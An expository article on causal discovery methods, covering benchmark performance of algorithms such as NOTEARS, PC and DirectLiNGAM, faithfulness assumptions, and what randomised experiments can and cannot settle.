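| Random graph | 25.6 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 64.0 |

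NOTEARS, introduced in 2018, turns the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem, and it inspired a large family of similar methods. On the original data it is almost perfect. On standardised data its predictions about interventions are hardly better than those of a random graph. PC and GES are unaffected because they rely on correlations. (Their scores are a little flattering, since Yi and colleagues counted every undirected line as pointing the right way.)

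Standardised data still contain a clue to the causal order, because the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain tends to rise along that order. Sorting variables by this share produces about as many intervention errors as GES and fewer than PC.

Whether using such a clue is cheating depends on the application. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* cites evidence that some real data may contain it too, and asks why researchers remove it from benchmarks while accepting other assumptions that are no easier to check. The question is fair, but a researcher who wants to rely on variances needs some reason to think the units are comparable, and such a reason is hard to see when the variables are incomes, blood pressures and years of schooling.

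### Random graphs and chains

The shape of the graph can matter as much as the variances. Kugler and his co-authors compared two algorithms on simulated linear models with 50 variables, 1,000 observations and non-Gaussian errors. DirectLiNGAM uses the distribution of the errors to direct every arrow, and these data satisfied all its assumptions. FLOP searches for the graph with the best BIC score and aims only to find the equivalence class. To get a single graph from FLOP, the researchers directed its undirected lines at random, without creating new colliders.

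On random graphs with an average degree of four, FLOP made fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM, even though it ignores the information that DirectLiNGAM relies on. These graphs contain many colliders, which fix the direction of most arrows, so their equivalence classes are small. Guessing the few remaining directions caused less error than DirectLiNGAM's estimation did.

On chains without colliders, the result was the opposite, and DirectLiNGAM did better than FLOP. A chain of 50 variables has 50 graphs in its equivalence class, one for each variable that could be the starting point, with all arrows pointing away from it. FLOP found the right connections but had to guess the starting point. If the true starting point is the tenth variable and the guess is the thirtieth, the 20 arrows between them are all backwards.

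The ranking of algorithms can also depend on the measure. In simulations with an average degree of eight, FLOP had fewer wrong arrows than DirectLiNGAM. DirectLiNGAM did better when Kugler and his co-authors counted the pairs of variables for which the learned graph would lead a researcher to adjust for the wrong variables. This count matters more to somebody planning an intervention, but many benchmarks report only the number of wrong arrows.

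### Density and strong faithfulness

DirectLiNGAM's accuracy was fairly stable as the graphs became denser, while FLOP's fell rapidly. Kugler and his co-authors connect FLOP's decline with violations of strong faithfulness, since correlations weaken as a variable gains causes. For example, if a variable's causes are independent, each with variance 1 and a coefficient of 0.6, and its error has variance 1, its correlation with each cause is 0.51 when it has one cause and 0.23 when it has 16.

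With 1,000 observations, adding an arrow improves the BIC score only if the relevant partial correlation is above about 0.083. Dependences weaker than 0.1 were already typical in the much smaller random models of Uhler and colleagues, so violations of strong faithfulness must have been common even in the sparse graphs where FLOP did well. Evidently, an algorithm can often succeed despite such violations.

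DirectLiNGAM became less accurate as the errors approached a Gaussian distribution, while FLOP was unaffected. Kugler and his co-authors know of no theory that relates the sample size DirectLiNGAM needs to how far the errors are from Gaussian. A user with 1,000 observations and slightly non-Gaussian errors therefore has little basis for judging whether the sample is large enough.

### Averages and worst cases

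A simulation estimates how often an algorithm fails on the kinds of model that the researcher chose to draw, whereas uniform consistency concerns the worst model. If an algorithm finds the right graph for all of 1,000 randomly drawn models, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 percent of such models. But no benchmark can rule out the failures used in the impossibility proof, which requires only one model at each sample size and allows that model to be chosen after the algorithm is fixed.

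Benchmarks can't confirm or refute pointwise consistency, which only describes what happens as the sample grows without limit. An algorithm that fails on every data set of 10,000 observations might still succeed with ten million, and one that does well at 10,000 might give a different answer with more data.

An algorithm's errors on a real system can be evidence against the assumptions behind its guarantee. For example, strong faithfulness with a given λ implies a sample size at which errors should be rare. If an algorithm with that guarantee were wrong on half of the samples of that size from a machine like the light tunnel, the machine would have to violate strong faithfulness at that λ or one of the other assumptions. For someone with a particular data set, average performance across simulated models may also be more useful than worst-case performance, provided that the models resemble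 the real system, which nobody can check from the simulation alone.

### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

In several recent studies, researchers deliberately violated an algorithm's assumptions and measured the effect on its accuracy. Yi and colleagues tested 12 algorithms under eight kinds of violation. In the linear setting, hidden confounders raised the graph errors of NOTEARS from 1.5 to 8.5 and those of PC from 12.4 to 18.1. When they added measurement error, the figures were 12.5 and 19.4.

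Yi and colleagues conclude that NOTEARS and its relatives are robust to every assumption violation they tested except rescaling. This finding is limited because the tests of all the other violations started from data in which variance was informative about the graph. Their basic linear model has equal error variances, and they cite a theorem that, under this condition, the graph with the smallest squared error is the true one in large samples. They also gave each method the settings that worked best on each data set, which a researcher who doesn't know the true graph cannot do.

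Their results for faithfulness are more informative. They made direct effects cancel inside triangles, a violation that can be impossible to detect. PC's graph errors rose only from 12.4 to 13.9, and its intervention errors hardly changed. Exact cancellation made little difference because PC was already making so many errors without it. At these sample sizes, ordinary sampling error and near-cancellations seem to be the larger problem.

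*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on time series, where the order of events rules out many wrong arrows. It covered 33 kinds of assumption violation, each at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs. The score was the number of errors divided by the number of true arrows, so lower is better and a method that returns no arrows scores 1. For delayed effects, a version of LiNGAM for time series had the best average score, 0.41, and a simple regression on past values scored 0.42. Ordinary correlations between past and present values scored 0.58, slightly better than PCMCI, a well-known adaptation of PC, which scored 0.60.

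The best method made about four errors for every ten true arrows, even with the cut-off for drawing an arrow chosen to minimise errors. When Stein and colleagues limited the methods to delays shorter than the longest real one, the best method's score worsened from 0.41 to 0.78, compared with only 0.43 when they allowed longer delays than necessary. A weighted combination of the methods scored 0.36, better than any single method, but the researchers had trained it on simulated examples of the same violations.

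### More data, more confidence in a false arrow

A larger sample can make a discovery algorithm more likely to err if one of its assumptions is false. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (Ghosh, Renooij and Kononova, 2026) considers two variables that have a hidden common cause and no arrow between them. A Bayesian method that assumes no hidden causes can explain their dependence only by adding a false arrow. With n observations, the graph with the false arrow scores higher once the partial correlation due to the confounder exceeds about √(ln n / n). This threshold falls from about 0.21 for 100 observations to 0.04 for 5,000 and 0.004 for a million, so weaker confounding is enough to produce the error in larger samples.

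The effect on the rest of the graph depends on the colliders. Suppose X2 is a collider, with true arrows X1 → X2 ← X3, and a hidden variable affects X1 and X3. A false arrow between X1 and X3 makes a triangle, in which no arrow's direction can be identified, so the method assigns lower probabilities to the two true arrows. Ghosh and colleagues call this a noisy failure, because the user can take the low probabilities as a warning.

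Suppose a fourth variable, X4, also causes X1. Without confounding, the data cannot determine the direction of the arrow X4 → X1, so the method gives it a probability of one half. With confounding, the false arrow X3 → X1 creates a new collider at X1, which fixes every direction in the graph. The method then becomes certain of both the true arrow X4 → X1 and the false one, so its confidence gives no warning of the error.

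They confirmed the pattern in simulations with five variables and 5,000 observations, where they could calculate the probabilities exactly. In one group of graphs, confounding raised the false arrow's average probability from 0.02 to 0.83, while the true arrows' average went from 0.85 to 0.87, so a user would have no way to tell the false arrow from the true ones. In another group, the false arrow reached 0.61, but the true arrows' average fell from 0.85 to 0.62.

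### Checking a graph without knowing the truth

Researchers usually have no true causal graph to compare an algorithm's output with, except in simulations and purpose-built machines. Schkoda and colleagues discuss a check that involves running the algorithm again on only some of the variables and seeing whether the new graph contradicts the first. Some disagreement is likely even when the algorithm works well, and the check includes no threshold for acceptable disagreement.

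Their own proposal, leave-one-variable-out, makes a numerical prediction instead. Suppose X and Z have a correlation of 0.8, and Z and Y have a correlation of 0.5. The researcher runs the algorithm once without Y and once without X. The first run gives X → Z, and the second gives Z → Y with no hidden common cause. Together they imply the chain X → Z → Y with no direct arrow from X to Y, since that arrow would have made X a hidden common cause of Z and Y in the second run. In a linear model, the correlation between X and Y should then be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two given correlations alone would allow anything from −0.12 to 0.92. The researcher can check the prediction against the full data. If the actual correlation is 0.7, at least one of the runs was wrong.

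The researcher repeats this for every pair where the graphs allow a prediction and averages the errors. Schkoda and colleagues compare this average with the average error of a baseline that uses no causal graph and assumes X and Y are independent given the other variables, or given a random selection of them. In the three-variable example the baseline also predicts 0.4, but in larger graphs its predictions usually differ from those of the algorithm's graphs. Schkoda and colleagues recommend rejecting the algorithm's output if its graphs predict no better than the baseline.

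In simulations, larger prediction errors went with worse graphs. The rank correlation was 0.66 for DirectLiNGAM with ten variables, but only 0.23 for RCD, an algorithm that allows hidden confounders, with five variables. These figures combine samples of 100 to 5,000 observations, so part of the relationship may arise because small samples make both the graphs and the predictions worse. The method could not make any prediction in 23 percent of the DirectLiNGAM runs.

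A failed check is good evidence that something is wrong. Passing is weaker evidence, because the prediction is about a correlation in the observed population, not the result of an intervention. With Gaussian errors, the wrong graph in the thermostat example would pass any such check, but turning up the heating would show that it is wrong.

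## What can be settled only by experiment?

In the thermostat example, observational data fit a graph in which the heating has no effect on the temperature. Someone can settle whether the heating does affect the temperature by flipping a coin every hour to decide whether the heating is on. Neither the window nor the temperature then influences the heating, so if the room is still warmer when the heating is on, the heating must be warming it.

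### What the coin flip changes

Randomising a variable X erases every arrow into X on the causal graph, including arrows from causes nobody has thought of. Reverse causation and common causes both require an arrow into X. So if X and Y are still associated after randomisation, X must cause Y, as Scheines explains in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*.

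In the smoking model with an effect of 0.73, the correlation between smoking and disease was only 0.01, and detecting it took 78,500 people. If an experimenter assigned smoking at random, with the same spread as before, the confounder would no longer affect smoking, though it would still affect disease. The correlation would then rise to about 0.51, and a study of 28 people would usually be enough to detect it.

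For a yes-or-no treatment, the effect now equals the difference in outcome rates between the treated and the untreated, so the uniformly consistent tests that Robins and colleagues describe for this difference also test the effect. Valid confidence intervals exist too. If n people are split evenly between two groups, the 95 percent interval extends at most about 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, whatever the confounders are. That is 20 percentage points for 100 people, 6 for 1,000 and 2 for 10,000.

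Scheines argues that observational studies can sometimes use essentially the same reasoning. His example is a survey of more than 10,000 Wisconsin high school seniors. Sex was independent of IQ, and independent of college plans given parental encouragement. Assuming faithfulness, it follows that encouragement affects college plans and that no hidden variable confounds the two. Sex serves the same purpose as the coin flip, because it is connected to encouragement but has no separate connection to college plans.

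An experimenter who assigns treatment by coin flip usually knows that the coin has no connection to the outcome except through the treatment. A survey researcher has to infer the same about a variable from an independence in a sample, which could also result from effects that nearly cancel. Scheines also left out socio-economic status for simplicity, although it could easily affect both encouragement and plans.

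### When a study finds no effect

Suppose that half of 10,000 patients receive a treatment, and exactly half of each group recover. If coin flips determined who got it, the 95 percent interval for the average effect runs from −2 to 2 percentage points. If doctors and patients chose instead, that interval describes only the association between treatment and recovery, and without assumptions about confounding, the average effect could be anywhere from about −50 to 50 points.

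Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example of an effect that an observational study would miss completely. It amounts to four equally common kinds of patient:

| Ordinarily gets the treatment? | Recovers if treated? | Recovers if untreated? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No |

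In the observational data, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, but the only patients who would benefit from the treatment never get it. In a trial, 75 percent of the treated and 50 percent of the untreated would recover, and a trial of about 110 patients would usually detect the difference. The faithfulness assumption rules out this exact model but not others very close to it.

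A trial can also miss differences between patients, because it measures an average. In another of their models, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Both arms of a trial then have a recovery rate of 50 percent, just as they would if the treatment made no difference. But a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it in this model, whereas the same patient would have died anyway if the treatment did nothing. A larger trial would not help, since no patient can be both treated and untreated. Researchers could discover the two kinds of patient only by measuring something that distinguishes them.

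### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples involve three levels of knowledge: what people observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened to a particular patient in other circumstances (a counterfactual). The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues states that, without causal assumptions, even complete knowledge of one level almost never determines everything at the next.

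The precise version of the theorem is about structural causal models. Such a model has a function for each measured variable, which gives its value from other measured variables and unmeasured background factors, and a probability distribution for the background factors. Together, the functions and the distribution determine the probabilities at all three levels. For a given model, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that shares its measured variables and its lower-level probabilities also shares its higher-level probabilities. According to the theorem, the models with any collapse have Lebesgue measure zero, as unfaithful models do, when models that agree on all three levels are counted as one.

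Observational data alone are never enough to determine the effects of all interventions, so the word "almost" is unnecessary for this collapse. If some measured variables affect others, a model in which one hidden variable determines them all can produce the same data, as with the two-variable table. If none affects another, a model in which one does can produce the same data, as with the four kinds of patient. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove this in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* while keeping the time order of the variables fixed, so knowing that order would not make the data sufficient.

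The impossibility results about sample size apply when the researcher assumes faithfulness but has limited data, whereas the hierarchy theorem applies even with an unlimited sample, as long as no such assumption is made. The theorem still permits partial answers, such as the Manski bounds on an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it does not show causal inference to be impossible in general, since knowledge of the causal graph can supply the missing information.

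### Can data confirm the missing assumptions?

Observational data cannot confirm an assumption strong enough to determine the effects of interventions from those data. Some model that violates the assumption always fits the data equally well but predicts a different effect for some intervention. An experiment can sometimes test the assumption, as the drug trials tested whether adjusting for measured confounders had been enough.

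Ibeling and Icard's main theorem addresses a similar question one level up, which is whether experiments could confirm an assumption that would let researchers deduce every counterfactual from experimental results. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some method converges on it whenever it is true, and keeps the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound at every sample size. By an earlier theorem, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly those that are open in the weak topology, meaning that if a hypothesis holds for one distribution, it also holds for every sufficiently similar one. For example, researchers can verify that a mean is not zero, but not that it is exactly zero.

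The experimental distributions that determine all counterfactuals provably form a meagre set. A meagre set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and this one contains no nonempty open set. So even a researcher who could sample from every conceivable experiment at every step could not verify any assumption that would justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions.

This limit matters more in some cases than in others. Suppose every patient recovers with a treatment and none recovers without it. Every patient then recovers only because of the treatment, but no finite trial can confirm that the rates are exactly 100 and 0 percent. If they are 99.9 and 0.1 percent, between 99.8 and 99.9 percent of patients still recover only because of the treatment, so the uncertainty about the exact rates matters little. But if half the patients in each arm recover, the share who recover only because of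 the treatment could be anywhere from zero to a half.

### How many experiments does a graph need?

An experiment that randomises one variable can reveal its effects but not its causes, so researchers have to combine several experiments to find a whole causal graph. *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2004) shows that N − 1 experiments are enough for more than two variables when each experiment randomises at most one of them.

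Randomising many variables at once, independently of each other, is far more efficient. Then log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough, rounded down if necessary, as Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) prove in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. For eight variables, that means four experiments instead of seven:

| Experiment | Randomise | Only observe |
|---|---|---|
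| 1 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G, H |
| 2 | A, B, E, F | C, D, G, H |
| 3 | A, C, E, G | B, D, F, H |
| 4 | nothing | all eight |

For every pair of variables, at least one experiment randomises one and leaves the other alone. Experiment 3 randomises C and leaves D alone. If the two are dependent whatever else is held fixed, C must be a direct cause of D. If they are not, either D causes C or there is no arrow between them. Experiment 4 distinguishes these possibilities because it involves no intervention, so an arrow from D to C would make them dependent.

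Purely passive observation is necessary here because the first three experiments all randomise A, which hides any arrow into A. If the graph contained only the other seven variables, three experiments would be enough, because no variable would be randomised in all of them. Randomising several variables at once saves many more experiments in big graphs. A thousand variables would take 999 experiments if researchers randomised one at a time, but only ten if they could randomise any number at once. If researchers can randomise at most two of the eight variables at once, they need five experiments.

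These numbers are for the worst case, in which an arrow joins every pair of variables and the choice of what to randomise first is unlucky. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not improve the worst case for single-variable experiments. In sparser graphs, colliders may reveal the directions of many arrows without any intervention.

The proofs assume that there are no unmeasured confounders, feedback loops or selection bias, and that each experiment reveals exactly the independences its graph entails. The last assumption includes faithfulness and perfect data, so the formulas give the number of experiments needed but not the number of people needed in each. For graphs with hidden variables, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2·log₂(N) larger ones, always suffice. With eight measured variables, that would be eight single-variable experiments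 or six larger ones.

### Experiments when effects cancel

Experiments can also miss a direct effect when something else cancels it out. If someone opens the window at random while the thermostat is working, the temperature stays the same, although the window has a direct effect on it. Biologists face the same problem when they disable a gene and another gene compensates.

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes a method that gets around this by intervening on several variables together. The method first intervenes on each variable alone and records what changes. Opening the window changes the heating, and changing the heating changes the temperature, so the window must be upstream of the temperature even though opening it alone has no visible effect on the temperature. The method therefore lists a direct arrow from window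 to temperature as a possibility. It then opens the window again while holding the heating fixed. The temperature now falls by 4 degrees, which confirms the arrow. If the temperature had stayed the same, the method would have deleted the arrow.

This relies on intervention-immediacy faithfulness. Under this assumption, if a direct arrow is the only route from one variable to another once researchers have fixed certain other variables, intervening on the first must change the distribution of the second. The assumption allows effects along different routes to cancel, because the experimenter can block all but one route.

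In linear models, a version with a minimum strength λ requires only that each structural coefficient be at least λ in absolute value. With ten arrows and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about 10 percent of models fail this condition at λ = 0.01. In simulations by Uhler and colleagues, about 90 percent of ten-variable models with a similar number of arrows violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01. The thresholds are not quite comparable, since one applies to coefficients and the other to partial correlations, but the difference is still large.

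Experimenters can also make a weak effect easier to detect by intervening more forcefully. Suppose a coefficient is 0.01 and the outcome's noise has a standard deviation of 1. Detecting the effect of a one-unit shift in the cause then takes about 157,000 measurements in each condition. A ten-unit shift reduces this to about 1,570, if the effect stays linear over that range.

Mazaheri and colleagues tested their method on simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows, using 1,000 samples per intervention. When interventions were strong and could fix any number of variables at once, the method made about four errors per graph. In models with cancelling paths, PC and another algorithm that uses conditional independences made about 15 to 19 errors, while the new method recovered most of the graph. With weak interventions, it had no clear advantage. The comparison itself favoured the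 new method, because only it had access to additional experiments on several variables at once.

The method needs far more experiments than the previous formulas suggest, and the number can grow with the square of the number of variables. Some experiments may have to fix all the variables but one. If researchers can intervene on only one variable at a time, they cannot distinguish A → B → C from the same graph with an extra arrow from A to C, unless they also test whether A and C are independent given B. The method also assumes no hidden confounders. Mazaheri and colleagues had no real data with interventions on so many variables, so it is not yet known how well the method works in a laboratory.

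### When the coin does not decide everything

Scheines calls an intervention ideal if it completely determines the treatment. Many trials fall short of this because some people ignore their assignment. Suppose researchers offer a drug to a random half of 10,000 patients, 60 percent of those patients take it, and nobody else can get it. Recovery is 6 percentage points higher, give or take 2, in the group offered the drug. Randomisation justifies attributing this difference to the offer. Comparing people who took the drug with people who did not would reintroduce confounding.

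For linear models, Scheines gives a way to recover the effect of the drug itself. The offer raises the share of people taking the drug by 0.6 and recovery by 6 points, so the drug's effect is 6/0.6 = 10 points, give or take about 3. This assumes the drug has the same effect on everyone. Otherwise, the figure applies only to people who would take it when offered. If only 5 percent took the drug, the margin of error would be about 39 points, but the researcher could see that from the data.

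The calculation also requires the offer to affect recovery only through the drug. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may feel better for that reason alone. Scheines calls an intervention with a separate path to the outcome "fat-hand", and such a path invalidates the inference. Assigning the offer by coin flip does not prevent this, which is why many trials give the control group a placebo.

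Small trials can be very inaccurate even if everyone complies. If researchers randomly divide 20 patients, ten of them severely ill, into two equal groups, there is an 18 percent chance that one group gets at least seven of the severely ill. A valid confidence interval allows for such imbalances, but it is wide as a result. With 100 patients, the margin of error can still be 20 points. An observational estimate that confounding shifts by only 5 points may well be closer to the truth than the trial's, but it is difficult to know that the shift is that small.

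A trial's result may not hold elsewhere. According to *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, extrapolating from experiments is relatively straightforward when the new cases follow the same probability distribution. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 2 points in mild cases and 18 points in severe ones. A trial with equal numbers of each finds an average effect of 10 points, but in a clinic where 90 percent of cases are mild, the average is 3.6 points. Researchers can correct for this if they know that severity is the only relevant difference between the trial's patients and the clinic's, but they can't learn that by randomising within the trial.

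### Interventions on ill-defined variables

All of this assumes that "setting X to x" describes one particular intervention. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use a hypothetical example about cholesterol to show how this can fail. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, HDL, which prevents heart disease in the example, and LDL, which causes it. Total cholesterol is medium if one of them is high and the other low:

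| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect. One drug might do it by raising HDL and lowering LDL, leaving a 10 percent chance of heart disease, and another might lower HDL and raise LDL, leaving an 80 percent chance. In the population, about 61 percent of people with medium cholesterol have heart disease, but that rate would not predict the result of either drug.

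A perfectly conducted trial of the first drug would find a rate of 10 percent, and nothing in its data would show that the result depended on how the drug changed total cholesterol. Other researchers testing the second drug would seem to contradict this result. Spirtes and Scheines think that this kind of ambiguity may explain some disagreements among experiments and between experiments and observational studies.

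Observational data can sometimes show whether the ambiguity matters. In the example, HDL also causes one other disease and LDL causes another. Among people with medium total cholesterol, 36 percent of those with the HDL-related disease have heart disease, compared with 77 percent of those without it. Total cholesterol evidently leaves out something relevant to heart disease.

In a second version of the example, only total cholesterol affects heart disease, and the rate of heart disease at the medium level is 30 percent, however someone reaches that level. Once we know the total, knowing whether someone has the other two diseases therefore doesn't help predict heart disease. Under a modified faithfulness assumption, a discovery algorithm can use this independence to infer that setting total cholesterol to medium would give a rate of 30 percent, even if it allows for ambiguous interventions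 and hidden common causes. Spirtes and Scheines did not know whether an algorithm could do this reliably in general.
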